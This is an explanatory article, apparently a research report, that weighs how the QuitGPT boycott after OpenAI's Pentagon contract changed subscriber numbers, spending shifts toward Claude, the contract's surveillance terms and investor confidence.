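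Part of that growth came before the Pentagon dispute. *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) presents card data showing that consumer spending on Claude picked up around the end of 2025. Anthropic had launched several popular products for businesses, and it made switching easier with a feature that imports a user's history from another chatbot.

The growth also seems to have lasted. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported in June that the number of Americans paying for Claude was about 75% higher than in January. This increase is smaller than the doubling Anthropic announced in March, but it is based on a sample of US card payments, while Anthropic was presumably counting customers worldwide.

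Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that Claude's share of daily users among seven leading apps in the US rose from roughly 4% in February to 10% in March, while ChatGPT's fell to 38.7% and the whole market grew 5%. ChatGPT's share in February was about 42%. If the seven apps had 100 daily users in February and 105 in March, Claude went from 4 to 10.5 and ChatGPT from 42 to about 40.6. Claude gained 6.5 users and ChatGPT lost only 1.4, so most of Claude's gain had no matching loss at ChatGPT. Some people probably used both, and new ChatGPT users may have replaced others who left.

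*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when developers released new models. The whole market tended to grow around the time of a launch, with little sign that one chatbot took users from another. A protest might work differently, since its purpose is to make people leave.

Among people in YipitData's panel who were already paying for both services, 25% had kept only Claude by June and 5% had kept only ChatGPT. Those who kept only Claude may have preferred it as a product, and YipitData warns that its figures don't show that Claude caused anyone to leave ChatGPT.

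Surveys by Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling firm Ipsos suggest that the change was small among the general public. They found that 3.0% of US adults had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Fewer than 100 people in each survey had used Claude. The first survey took place after the Pentagon deal, so the results don't show how many people used Claude before the rush.

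### Switching or leaving

QuitGPT recommended Claude and Gemini as well as smaller services that it considered more private. That makes sense for a campaign that wants to punish one company, because a rival's gain adds to the pressure. It makes much less sense for someone who wants the whole industry to have less money. This table shows the yearly effect of 100,000 people who had each paid OpenAI $20 a month:

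| What they do | OpenAI | Other frontier developers | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 a month for Claude | −$24 million | +$24 million | 0 |
| Pay $63 a month for Claude | −$24 million | +$76 million | +$52 million |
| Stop paying for AI | −$24 million | 0 | −$24 million |

The average paying Claude customer spent $63 in March 2026, according to Frommer, compared with $22 at OpenAI. Someone who switched in protest would probably spend less than $63, since Claude's average includes many programmers on plans that cost $100 or $200 a month. But even a few heavy users among those who switched could make up for the revenue lost from people who stopped paying for AI altogether.

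The timing also helped Anthropic. In March it was about two months from its $65 billion funding round, and the new subscribers gave it faster growth to show investors.

A boycott of the whole industry avoids this problem. In September, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus called for one in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. He argued that the leading laboratories were knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, and had no serious plan for the risks. On that view, moving from ChatGPT to Claude achieves almost nothing. But giving up chatbots altogether is much harder than switching, because there is no equally good replacement.

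### What changed in the Pentagon contract

OpenAI changed its position within three days. On Monday 2 March, Sam Altman told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He had asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on new wording but hadn't yet signed it.

The new wording barred intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. It covered personal data that the government buys, such as location records, whereas the earlier contract had mentioned only "private information". Altman also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency couldn't use the service without a further change to the contract.

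The organisers got only part of what they wanted, and OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the surveillance terms a significant improvement but pointed out that they didn't address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

Lost fees probably didn't cause the change, because three days was too short for cancellations to reduce OpenAI's revenue much. Damage to its reputation is a better explanation. Altman told staff that the deal had brought "extremely difficult brand consequences", according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman defends Pentagon deal internally, calls backlash 'really painful'* (2026). Pressure from employees may have mattered just as much. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one OpenAI researcher wrote publicly that the deal wasn't worth it.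 Civil liberties experts were also criticising the contract, and nobody can separate QuitGPT's influence from theirs.

The contract was also small enough that a boycott could affect OpenAI's decision about it. About 830,000 subscribers paying $240 a year each bring in $200 million a year, which is the contract's maximum value. OpenAI might reasonably give up the contract to keep that many subscribers, even though losing them would barely affect the company as a whole.

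### Investors and business customers

Investors kept buying OpenAI's shares during the boycott. In the month after the Pentagon deal, when uninstalls were at their highest, they added $12 billion to the company's March funding round, which is 100 times what 500,000 subscribers pay in a year.

News about users can still affect share prices. On 28 April, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% and AMD's 11% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026). OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait".

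The boycott can't explain much of that shortfall. One missed target was a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed, and ChatGPT was still about 100 million short in February. According to Business Standard (2026), the Journal linked the missed sales targets to Anthropic's success with programmers and businesses, and described subscriber losses as a continuing problem as Gemini became more popular. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year to January. Fortune (2025) reported in October that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions in Europe's major markets had been flat for four months.

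Campaigners could have more influence per person by targeting business contracts. At the University of Edinburgh, one organiser collected 500 signatures asking the university to end a contract worth more than $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 subscribers pay. But there is little evidence that businesses left OpenAI over the Pentagon deal. Anthropic had been gaining business customers since 2023, mostly because they liked its products.

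### Can a boycott break a company with heavy losses?

The historian Rutger Bregman thinks OpenAI's losses make it an unusually good target for a boycott. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. He says campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because people had to give up too much to leave, whereas cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and the alternatives are as good. He adds that investors watch OpenAI's subscriber numbers closely, so each cancellation hurts OpenAI by more than the lost fee.

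Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, argued that reducing OpenAI's subscriber numbers could lower share prices and put pressure on Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

OpenAI depends on investors' confidence, so a large and lasting loss of customers could hurt it badly. But customers' fees cover less than half of its spending. If losing 500,000 subscribers also led investors to give OpenAI $120 million less, the lost fees and investment together would equal about 0.5% of its expected cash burn.

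Bregman compares the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, which lasted 381 days. Most of the bus company's passengers were Black, so the boycott took away most of its customers. The organisers' figure of 200,000 cancellations is equal to about 0.4% of ChatGPT's paying consumers.

Alberto calls the boycott a "rounding error" in OpenAI's business and compares it with a 2018 experiment on social conventions, in which a committed minority could change a group's behaviour once it reached about 25% of the members. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people, though Alberto admits that this threshold may be too high for a product that is so easy to replace. To cut OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue by 5%, about 7.3 million people, or roughly one in seven of those paying in February, would have to cancel for a year.
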